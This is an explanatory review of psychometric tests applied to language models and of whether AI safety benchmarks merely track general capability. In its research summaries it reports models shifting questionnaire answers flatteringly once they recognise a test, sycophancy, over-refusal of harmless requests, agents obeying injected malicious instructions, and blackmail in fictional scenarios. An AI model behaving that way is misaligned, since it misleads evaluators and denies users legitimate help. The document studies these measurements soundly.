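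Varying the items on a test does not remove an influence they all share. Intelligence tests rely on this, because mixing words, numbers and shapes averages out what is specific to each and leaves *g*. On a test of social judgment, the same mixing would preserve *g* along with the target trait if every item required reasoning. If each item in the example with 20 separate nuisance factors also loads .20 on *g*, replacing an equal amount of random error, the trait's share of the variance in total scores falls from 79% to 67%. *g* then accounts for 17% of that variance, although it explains only 4% of the variance in any one item.

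To cancel *g*, the test would need some items that load on it negatively. Personality questionnaires have a few, such as the items about cleaning and tidiness that Anglim and colleagues found correlate negatively with intelligence. Tests with right and wrong answers almost never have any, because being able to reason well rarely makes people more likely to get a question wrong.

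## Human personality and emotional intelligence tests given to language models

A large language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from huge amounts of text to continue a given text, called the prompt. Researchers have put many human tests into prompts and scored the models' answers as they would a person's. In people, questionnaire scores depend much less on ability than scores on tests with right answers do. This difference is less clear for a language model, because it may use the same language skill to respond to the questionnaire item "I am the life of the party" as to answer a vocabulary question.

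### Emotional intelligence tests

The earliest scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of emotion understanding for both people and models, and compared the models' scores with those of more than 500 adults. Every model tested in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) scored below 65% on multiple-choice questions about understanding emotions and applying that understanding.

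In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five published tests in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times. Two of the tests are about identifying what someone in a short scenario is feeling, and the other three are about how to handle feelings. The human scores used for comparison come from the tests' original validation studies.

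| Test | Models, proportion correct | People, proportion correct |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | .78 | .60 |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | .85 | .67 |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | .78 | .52 |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), regulation | .86 | .56 |
| GECo, management | .75 | .45 |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The gap depends partly on which people took the tests. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the GECo management questions to 97 people recruited online, who averaged .54, compared with .45 for the earlier group. Using the newer average would reduce the models' lead on that test from .30 to .21.

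Memorization is unlikely to be the main explanation for the models' lead. The models might have seen some of the questions during training, because the full text of the first three tests is available online. But their lead was larger on the GECo regulation questions, which copyright prevented Schlegel and colleagues from reprinting, than on any of those three tests.

A high score on the regulation questions also means something different for a model than for a person. People's scores on them were largely unrelated to ability, perhaps because people were reporting their habits. A language model has no habitual reaction to an unfair boss, and Schlegel and colleagues asked for the correct option. The models' score of .86 shows that they can identify the strategies psychologists recommend, so for them the questions are closer to a test of knowledge.

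Question difficulty also differs between models and people. The six models largely agreed on which questions they got right (an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, of .88), but their success rates on individual questions correlated only .46 with people's. The tests did little to distinguish the models from one another, with overall averages ranging only from .76 to .84.

Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave both versions to 467 people. The new tests correlated less with vocabulary on average (.14, against .24 for the originals) and less with other emotional intelligence tests (.24, against .32), though neither difference was statistically significant. The lower correlation with vocabulary could mean that the new tests were more independent of ability, but because both correlations were lower, the new tests may just have measured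 emotional intelligence less well.

### EQ-Bench and general capability

Six similar models are too few to show whether emotional intelligence scores depend on general capability, the AI counterpart of *g*. Paech (2023) compared a wider range of models on a new benchmark, EQ-Bench, in which models predict how intensely characters in a dialogue feel various emotions. EQ-Bench scores correlated .97 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and Paech suggested that the two benchmarks might capture similar aspects of broad intelligence.

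In people, ability tests of emotional intelligence correlate only about .3 with ability. One reason for the much higher figure is that the models differed enormously in capability, and a wide range raises correlations. If *u* is the standard deviation of capability in a narrower group of models divided by that in the original group, the correlation in the narrower group should be

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^{2}+r^{2}u^{2}}}$$

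provided that the relation is linear and the scatter around it is the same everywhere. With *r* = .97, the correlation falls to .89 in a group with half the original spread, and to .71 in a group with a quarter of it. Someone choosing between a few leading models could therefore learn more from EQ-Bench than the .97 suggests.

Subtracting MMLU scores from EQ-Bench scores would be a poor way to isolate emotional skill, because so little variance would remain. By the formula for residualized scores, the remainder would have a reliability of .66 if EQ-Bench's reliability were .98, and only .32 if it were .96.

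Newer benchmarks have changed the task instead. EQ-Bench's third version puts models through difficult role-plays, and the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 compares their responses in pairs on criteria such as empathy and depth of insight. This makes the benchmark less like an exam, but it makes the judge's preferences a possible nuisance factor. A judge model could penalize unusual skill that it fails to recognize, as could the majority scoring in the original MSCEIT.

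Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) argue in *AttuneBench* that existing tests don't directly measure how models respond to someone's feelings over a real conversation, because they rely on invented prompts, single exchanges or outside annotators. On the AttuneBench leaderboard, models rank differently depending on the measure, and the benchmark's developers advise against relying on the overall score alone. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, also describe models' emotional intelligence as divided across perception, cognition and interaction.

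These results may be compatible with a correlation of .97, despite the apparent conflict. Models of similar overall capability can easily have different strengths, and random error can also change the order of models with close scores. To show that conversational scores are independent of general capability, a study would need to report each measure's reliability and its correlation with capability benchmarks.

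### Socially desirable answers

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models' questionnaire answers can shift in a flattering direction, as job applicants' do. The researchers gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. A personality test is easy to recognize from 20 questions but hard to recognize from one.

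As the number of questions per batch increased from one to 20, GPT-4's scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose by .73 to .96 points on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell by .85. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. The table shows the shift between batches of one and ten questions for all eight models.

| Developer | Model | Shift, in human standard deviations |
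|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | text-davinci-002 | .37 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | .48 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | .29 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | .62 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | .18 |
| Meta | Llama 3 | .98 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | .36 |

Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models are more biased. The table supports this within each developer's models. Both Llama models have 70 billion parameters, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to size. Claude 3 Haiku and Opus are from the same generation, but Haiku is smaller. The pattern is weaker across developers, since Haiku is newer than GPT-3.5 but shifted less. Eight models from 2024 or earlier are also a weak basis for predicting how current ones behave.

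The shift seems to depend on recognizing the test. Given five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey and showed it only one question, its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five questions without being told. This makes it unlikely that larger batches increase the shift only because models keep later answers consistent with earlier ones.

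Paraphrasing the questions, shuffling them and changing the temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) made little difference. Rewording every item in reverse, with negations, cut GPT-4's shift to .54 standard deviations. A habit of agreeing with everything doesn't seem to explain this drop, because wording all the items positively should then have increased the shift for most traits, and it didn't.

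The experiment shows that GPT-4's scores depend on the testing situation, but it gives no reason to treat either set of scores as the model's real personality. Calling the shift faking would assume that the single-question answers are honest. Those scores were between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the middle of the scale, so they could equally reflect noncommittal answers to questions without context.

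Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) supplied the missing baseline in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They wrote 50 fictional personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine models answer as each persona, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. The models rated 60 statements one at a time and also compared the same statements in 30 pairs. The statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable, differing by at most .18 on a nine-point scale.

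The ratings shifted strongly toward the desirable end in all nine models. The paired format reduced the shift substantially while largely preserving the differences between personas. Okada and colleagues' effect size divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, so it can be large even when the shift is small. If 50 personas moved by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size would be 3. This effect size therefore isn't comparable with Salecha and colleagues' 1.20. Because the models were instructed to make a good impression, the study is also more like laboratory research on faking than like real hiring.

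### Whether a score means the same thing in a model

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) give the most thorough defense of personality testing for language models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models by the standards psychologists apply to human questionnaires. To mimic the variation in a human sample, they combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing the questions and five ways of presenting the answer options, giving 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent completed two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related qualities. They presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

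Base models, which have learned only to continue text, failed because their scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires were almost unrelated, with average correlations between −.01 and .05. Models further trained to follow instructions did much better, and larger ones generally did best. For Google's Flan-PaLM 540B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores for the same trait correlated .90 on average, about .5 more than scores for different traits did. The larger instruction-trained models also mostly reproduced relations that psychologists find in people, such as a negative correlation between agreeableness and aggression.

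This is good evidence of convergent and discriminant validity among questionnaires, but even the aggression scores came from a questionnaire. Studies of integrity tests had the same weakness when they compared scores with people's own admissions. A model that has learned which statements go together in human writing could produce all of these correlations without any tendency to act agreeably. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the skills behind language understanding help models emulate personality, and note that validity improved along with performance on reading and reasoning tasks. If so, consistent personality scores are partly a sign of general capability, even when the scores for individual traits are not.

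The researchers also used adjectives in the prompt to set a trait at one of nine levels, and the questionnaire scores generally rose and fell with the level. The assigned personality also showed in social media posts that the models wrote, so the evidence doesn't come only from questionnaires. It shows that a model can write in a requested style, but not what a user should expect without such a request.

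Other researchers have rejected the comparison with people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) was an early objection. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) found that GPT-3.5's personality scores varied considerably between testing occasions. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) ran factor analyses on answers from OpenAI models and could not recover the five traits, probably because the factors correlated too strongly. Socially desirable answering could produce this result, because if every answer moves toward the flattering end, desirability acts as a general factor, much as distress does in the MMPI.

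*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites further work in which models' answers changed with prompt formatting and failed tests of measurement invariance. These tests check whether items relate to a trait in the same way in two groups. Without invariance, a conscientiousness score of 4 may mean something different for a model than for a person, so human norms are a doubtful guide to the model's score.

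### Predicting what models do

According to Kocielnik and colleagues, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models gave coherent personality profiles that did not predict their choices in behavioral tasks. But broad traits predict particular actions only weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed about .20. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared Big Five items with items about the exact behavior being tested, such as an intention "to flip cards carefully" in a card game. In people, such specific intentions correlate with behavior at about .47.

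The study tested 11 models on risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Each model answered the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation, under 54 combinations of settings such as temperature and wording of the instructions. The specific items correlated with honesty at .67, sycophancy at .47 and risk-taking at .22, while the best Big Five correlations for the same three tasks were only .06 to .07. Of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behavior, three were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

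This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Big Five. The correlations come from one model under different settings, and changing the temperature may barely alter a model's conscientiousness score, in which case the score could not predict much. The margins of error are also wide enough to include correlations of around .10, which would not be unusual in people.

The success of the specific items is also less impressive than it looks, because the model could still see its earlier answers while doing the task. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that models asked to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, tended to adopt it. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the relation between answers and behavior disappeared for sycophancy but persisted for implicit bias and, to some extent, honesty. Sycophantic behavior itself did not carry over from one conversation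 to the next, so there was no stable tendency for a questionnaire to measure. Assigning personas made the self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make behavior match them.

For implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to categorize without bias gave more stereotyped responses (a correlation of −.59). Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. That explanation is speculative for language models. Someone auditing a model for bias would have to know about this pattern in advance to recognize a strong stated intention to avoid bias as a warning sign.

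The direction of the relation also varied between models. Across the tasks, self-reports correlated .75 with behavior for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from the same developer. Comparing their stated intentions would therefore be a poor way for a customer to choose between them, because higher self-reports tended to go with more of the behavior in Haiku and less of it in Sonnet.

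## How far AI safety benchmarks track general capability

AI safety researchers mostly use benchmarks written for models, which score what a model answers or does instead of how it describes itself. This avoids the gap between a model's stated intentions and its behavior. But like other tests with right answers, these benchmarks may be easier for more capable models, whatever the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

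### The capability component

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, was the first paper to check how closely many safety benchmarks track general capability. Its title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a truthfulness benchmark, and advertise the gain as the result of safety work.

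They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They standardized each benchmark's scores across models and used principal components analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. Model *i*'s capability score is

$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is its standardized score on benchmark *j*. The analysis chooses the weights $w_j$ to make the variance of the scores as large as possible, with the squared weights adding up to 1.

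This single component accounted for 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated .68 on average, well above the .30 to .50 typical of human mental tests. With 12 tests, average correlations of .30 to .50 would give a first component that accounts for only about 36% to 54% of the variance. Part of the difference arises because the models ranged widely in size, from half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024. A sample of people who varied as much in ability would also produce higher correlations.

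Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and correlated each ranking with the ranking by capability score.

### Which benchmarks followed capability

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | .89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | .82 |
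| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool earlier models | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | .79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | .62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | .33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | .29 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −.28 |
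| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −.88 |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below .40 as low and compared the high ones with the average correlation of .68 among capability benchmarks. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability.

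The results for ethics resemble a pattern in psychology, where tests track general ability more closely when they ask people for the best response to a problem than when they ask what they would do. ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes moral considerations, and its scores rose with capability. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what models tend to do, and their scores fell as capability rose. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation with capability. Their results for adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail, justify the warning. Researchers defend ANLI and jailbreak tests with similar arguments, but ANLI correlated .82 with capability and three jailbreak tests correlated between −.28 and −.43.

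WMDP scores have a strong negative correlation with capability, so a developer can't raise them just by training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark safe from safetywashing for this reason. But the scores still depend strongly on capability. WMDP is a knowledge test on which wrong answers count as safe, and it shares about as much variance with capability as QuALITY does.

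The less extreme correlations are imprecise. Even if all 26 models were independent, an observed correlation of .29 would be compatible with true values from about −.11 to .61. Many of the models came from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is larger. The high correlations also depend on how widely the models vary in capability. A correlation of .80 would fall to about .55 among models with half the spread in capability, according to the formula for range restriction.

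The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. If *C* is the model's confidence and *p* its actual accuracy at that level of confidence, the Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\mathbb{E}\big[(p-C)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

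The Brier score, on which lower is better, is the sum of calibration error and a second term that becomes small when a model is nearly always right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0 + .24 = .24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims certainty is less well calibrated, yet it gets a better score of .01 + .09 = .10. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated .96 with accuracy, while a measure based on calibration error alone correlated only .20.

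Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and that they design benchmarks for which this correlation is low. They also want developers to stop using benchmarks that mostly track capability to claim safety progress.

### Agreement among safety benchmarks

A low correlation with capability is only discriminant evidence. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, also looked for convergent evidence. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark by what its developers said it measured. Four labels were for capability, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven were for safety: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behavior.

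The analysis excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were nearly all the same, and four because the results depended too much on how models formatted their answers. Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models in fairly similar orders. Benchmarks for refusal, safety detection and bias often did not, and many correlations within these groups were close to zero or negative.

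If bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another, the low correlations with capability that Ren and colleagues found may just mean that these benchmarks have little in common with anything. Desai and colleagues caution that the benchmarks need not be badly made. "Bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, and a model can avoid gender stereotypes while favoring one group in loan decisions. In that case, a developer who reports one bias benchmark has little basis for a claim about bias in general.

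Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched those on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks, so a capability benchmark's label made little difference to how models ranked.

Four kinds of safety benchmark correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Ethics and bias scores tended to rise with capability, while privacy and unsafe behavior scores had strong negative correlations with it. Desai and colleagues checked these results with individual answers. For pairs of benchmarks, they fitted one item response model that gave each AI model a single trait and another that gave it a separate trait for each benchmark, then compared how well the two predicted held-out answers. They measured prediction by AUC, which is .5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

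| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from using two traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | .012 |
| An ethics and a capability benchmark | .012 |
| An unsafe behavior and a capability benchmark | .016 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | .032 |
| A refusal and an over-refusal benchmark | .062 |

One trait can therefore represent an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark with about as little loss as it can two capability benchmarks. For unsafe behavior, Desai and colleagues first had to reverse the scores, because their one-trait model cannot represent a negative relation. The same limitation affects the last row, because refusal and over-refusal scores are strongly negatively correlated. Unless one of them is reversed, the large gain does not show that they reflect separate traits, since they could be one trait scored in opposite directions.

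The main findings held when Desai and colleagues separately analyzed models released before and after October 2024. This makes it less likely that the dependence on capability was limited to the older models that Ren and colleagues tested.

### Score format

Desai and colleagues found that test format, a concern in early research on social intelligence, also affects AI benchmarks. One benchmark's gender bias score correlated more strongly with its own racial bias score than with gender bias scores from other benchmarks. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks did than like refusal benchmarks in which another language model judges the models' free responses.

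Desai and colleagues compared the two influences by predicting the correlation between each pair of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether they shared a label and whether they shared a score format. When they distinguished three formats (multiple choice, free responses checked against an exact answer, and free responses graded by a language model), the coefficient for a shared format was .28, twice the .14 for a shared label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to .53 and the one for label fell to −.06.

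Label and format overlap in this comparison because language models grade the refusal benchmarks that use free responses, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the result is due to each. Still, the result means that two safety benchmarks can agree because they use the same kind of judge. To show convincingly that a refusal score measures refusal, researchers should compare it with one obtained in a different format.

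### The BBQ-accuracy test

BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, and companies often report its accuracy score as their only bias result when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it relies on a stereotype or simply because it reasons badly.

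Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning than to bias. Its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, exceeded its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks by .15 (95% interval .07 to .23). A second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was more closely related to knowledge than to bias, by .14. In this benchmark, models predict people's incomes and are penalized for differences between demographic groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may make more unequal predictions and score worse.

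A mislabeled benchmark can fail this test fairly easily, but a sound one could fail it too. Bias benchmarks agree so weakly with one another that even a moderate correlation with reasoning is enough to make one fail. By contrast, Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, was much more closely related to its own group than to any capability group they tried.

BBQ also includes questions that contain enough information to answer. Ren and colleagues scored the two kinds separately and found that scores on the answerable questions correlated .77 with capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones correlated −.37. If the same holds for newer models, the answerable questions could be the main reason overall accuracy rises with reasoning ability, and developers could avoid much of the problem by reporting scores on the ambiguous questions separately.

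### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. The study used up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each one is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they work with, and AgentHarm tests whether they carry out harmful tasks for a user. The researchers, who had no institutional affiliation, planned some stages after seeing earlier results and call the whole analysis exploratory.

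R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe). In the version they used, 301 of 571 records were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571, or .527, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\times .527\times 1}{.527+1}\approx .690$$

This beats five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Two other metrics are more informative. Specificity is the share of harmless records a model correctly calls harmless, and balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and recall. In the table below, the recall figures and the F1 for Llama-3.1-8B are calculated from the other results.

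| | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | .00 | .50 | .69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | .04 | .52 | .70 |
| o3-mini | .55 | .97 | .76 | .70 |
| Always "harmless" | .00 | 1.00 | .50 | .00 |

Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything, while o3-mini rarely flags a harmless record but misses almost half of the unsafe ones. F1 can't distinguish them.

The correlation with capability also depended on the metric. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, correlated .71 with R-Judge's balanced accuracy and .76 with its F1, but only .16 with its specificity. The low correlation does not make specificity a better measure of safety, because a model can get perfect specificity by labeling everything harmless. Specificity depends heavily on how readily a model labels something unsafe, which may be nearly independent of capability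 and still reveal little about how well the model recognizes danger.

The .16 correlation between MMLU and specificity also shows how unstable such correlations are. It was .85 among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, and even with 20 models, .16 is compatible with true values from roughly −.30 to .56. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm also disappeared as models were added, with the correlation going from −.64 among seven models to .02 among 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven models from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave correlations of at least .5 in either direction.

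The agent benchmarks ranked the 18 models quite differently. Unreliable scores were probably not the cause, because R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm all had reliabilities of .96 or higher when Wang and colleagues compared halves of each test. The benchmarks measure different behavior, so there is no reason to expect them to agree, but a company could choose a different model depending on which benchmark it used.

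### What remained after adjusting for capability

Wang and colleagues also asked whether safety scores were related to outside measures after adjusting for capability, which they measured by averaging scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The outside measures were success at customer service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. They calculated partial rank correlations, each based on 19 to 21 models.

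| Predictor | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | .60 | −.44 | .08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −.09 | .37 | −.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | .19 | .04 | −.20 |
| InjecAgent | .16 | .28 | .21 |
| AgentHarm | −.23 | .13 | .72 |

Of the adjusted correlations, only the .72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance was clearly different from zero, and its 95% interval ran from .17 to .97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that they agree but not that AgentHarm measures safety more broadly. The correlation leaves out two models without usable AgentHarm results. If both had been very safe, the interval would include zero.

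The other results leave open whether the safety scores add anything, because the study included only 18 models. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about .62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of .40. Few correlations between a human personality trait and job performance would be large enough to show up in a study this small.

Adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores removes only the effect of academic knowledge. An agent that fails at a harmful task because it can't use the tools counts as safe on AgentHarm, and adjusting for knowledge may not correct for this. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models and one of the lowest GPQA scores. It may have refused more often or been less able to finish the tasks.

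### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for the factors behind eight safety benchmarks. They collected answers from 192 models and used item response theory to estimate each model's level on each benchmark. They ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. A single safety factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%.

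| Factor | Benchmarks | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | By language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | By a text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | By searching for set phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at .89. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated with them at −.77 and −.67. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones that look harmful. This supports interpreting Desai and colleagues' results as one trait scored in opposite directions.

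A developer can raise a refusal score by making a model refuse nearly everything suspicious, just as a program can score well on R-Judge by always answering "unsafe". Averaging the three scores hides this, because refusing more raises two of them and lowers the third, OR-Bench-Hard. The average correlation among the three is −.18, but it becomes .78 if OR-Bench-Hard is reversed. With that reversal, the average score consistently measures strictness, but a stricter model is not always safer or more useful. A developer who wants to show that a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones needs to report how often it refuses each.

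The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" well established, because their criteria gave conflicting results for the third. Two of the factors rest on just two benchmarks each, and the benchmarks group exactly by scoring method. Desai and colleagues found an effect of format, so "contextual harm" could partly reflect how readily a model uses the phrases that the scoring programs search for. A shared scoring method is less likely to explain the refusal factor, because it wouldn't obviously make OR-Bench-Hard correlate negatively with the others.

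Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not include a capability benchmark, so their study can't show whether any of their factors follows capability. Truthfulness is the most likely to, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of .81 between capability and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, the truthfulness factor was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (.01), as would be expected if truthfulness largely reflected capability and refusal strictness largely reflected the developer's policy. Adding MMLU to their analysis would test this.

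### Whether safety should be independent of capability

Some safety properties require capability. A model can't warn a patient about a drug interaction it hasn't learned, or identify a long computer program as malicious if it can't work out what the program does. A truthfulness benchmark that didn't correlate with capability at all would be suspicious for the same reason that some psychologists distrusted a measure of social intelligence that didn't correlate at all with other kinds of intelligence.

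Capability can also make a model more dangerous. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that GPT-5 is far better than GPT-2 by ordinary standards but may be less safe, because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. On this view, a good test of dangerous knowledge should correlate strongly and negatively with capability, as WMDP does, and a correlation near zero would suggest a problem.

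Ren and colleagues accept much of this, including that more capable systems cause fewer accidents and could do more harm in the wrong hands. They mainly argue that safety researchers should work on problems that gains in capability won't solve. If a benchmark measures a safety property well and scores rise with capability, they reason, the property will probably improve as developers build more capable models.

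That argument needs more than a high correlation, because a rank correlation reflects the order of models' scores but not how much the scores improve. If each more capable model were truthful on only 0.1% more questions than the last, the correlation would be 1, but truthfulness would still be far from solved. Ren and colleagues therefore consider how steeply scores rise with capability. Even a steep rise among current models doesn't guarantee that the property will hold in unusual situations or in later models. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures matter, current benchmarks don't capture them. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the failures are unimportant.

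A correlation across models also does not explain why capability and safety scores are related. Companies with more money may train more capable models and spend more on safety training. The scores would then correlate even if neither capability nor safety affected the other, and subtracting capability would remove some of the effect of the safety training. Psychologists have the same problem when they subtract a desirability score from a personality score without knowing whether the overlap reflects exaggeration or a real trait.

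Whether to subtract capability depends on what the score is for. Suppose that, based on capability, we expect a strong model to answer 85% of questions truthfully and a weak model to answer 50%, but the strong model answers 83% and the weak model 58%. The weak model did better than expected, which may interest a researcher studying what its developer did differently, but the strong model is still the better choice for someone who needs medical information. If a developer claims that its safety work improved truthfulness, the best evidence is a comparison of the same model with and without that work. Ren and colleagues doubt that such a norm would last, because researchers in other areas have drifted back to measures that reward capability.

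Subtracting capability from the scores is technically feasible for many benchmarks. If a benchmark has a reliability of .95 and correlates .80 with capability, the residual has a reliability of about .86. EQ-Bench, by contrast, correlates .97 with MMLU, which leaves almost nothing to measure. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component from every benchmark as a next step. If the residuals of benchmarks with the same label then agreed, that would be good evidence that safety benchmarks share something besides capability.

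Ren and colleagues' advice to design benchmarks with low capability correlations is riskier, because adding noise also lowers a correlation. If the error-free part of a benchmark correlates .80 with capability, a version with a reliability of .25 would correlate only .40, which is their threshold for a low correlation. The Golden Rule procedure similarly favored poor test questions. Developers should therefore report a benchmark's reliability and its agreement with similar benchmarks alongside its correlation with capability.

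There is evidence that capability does not determine how safely a model behaves. The more capable models that Wang and colleagues tested avoided blackmail and leaks in anywhere from 1% to 100% of decisions, depending on the model. A safety benchmark should detect such differences. To show that it does, researchers would have to check whether its scores predict harm in actual use after controlling for capability. Wang and colleagues ran a test closer to this, but with about 20 models and with simulated tasks and fictional scenarios as the outcomes. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% relied on exchanges of a single prompt and a single response, which are unlike many of the situations in which people now use these models.

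## Item analysis of AI benchmarks, and where the comparison with people fails

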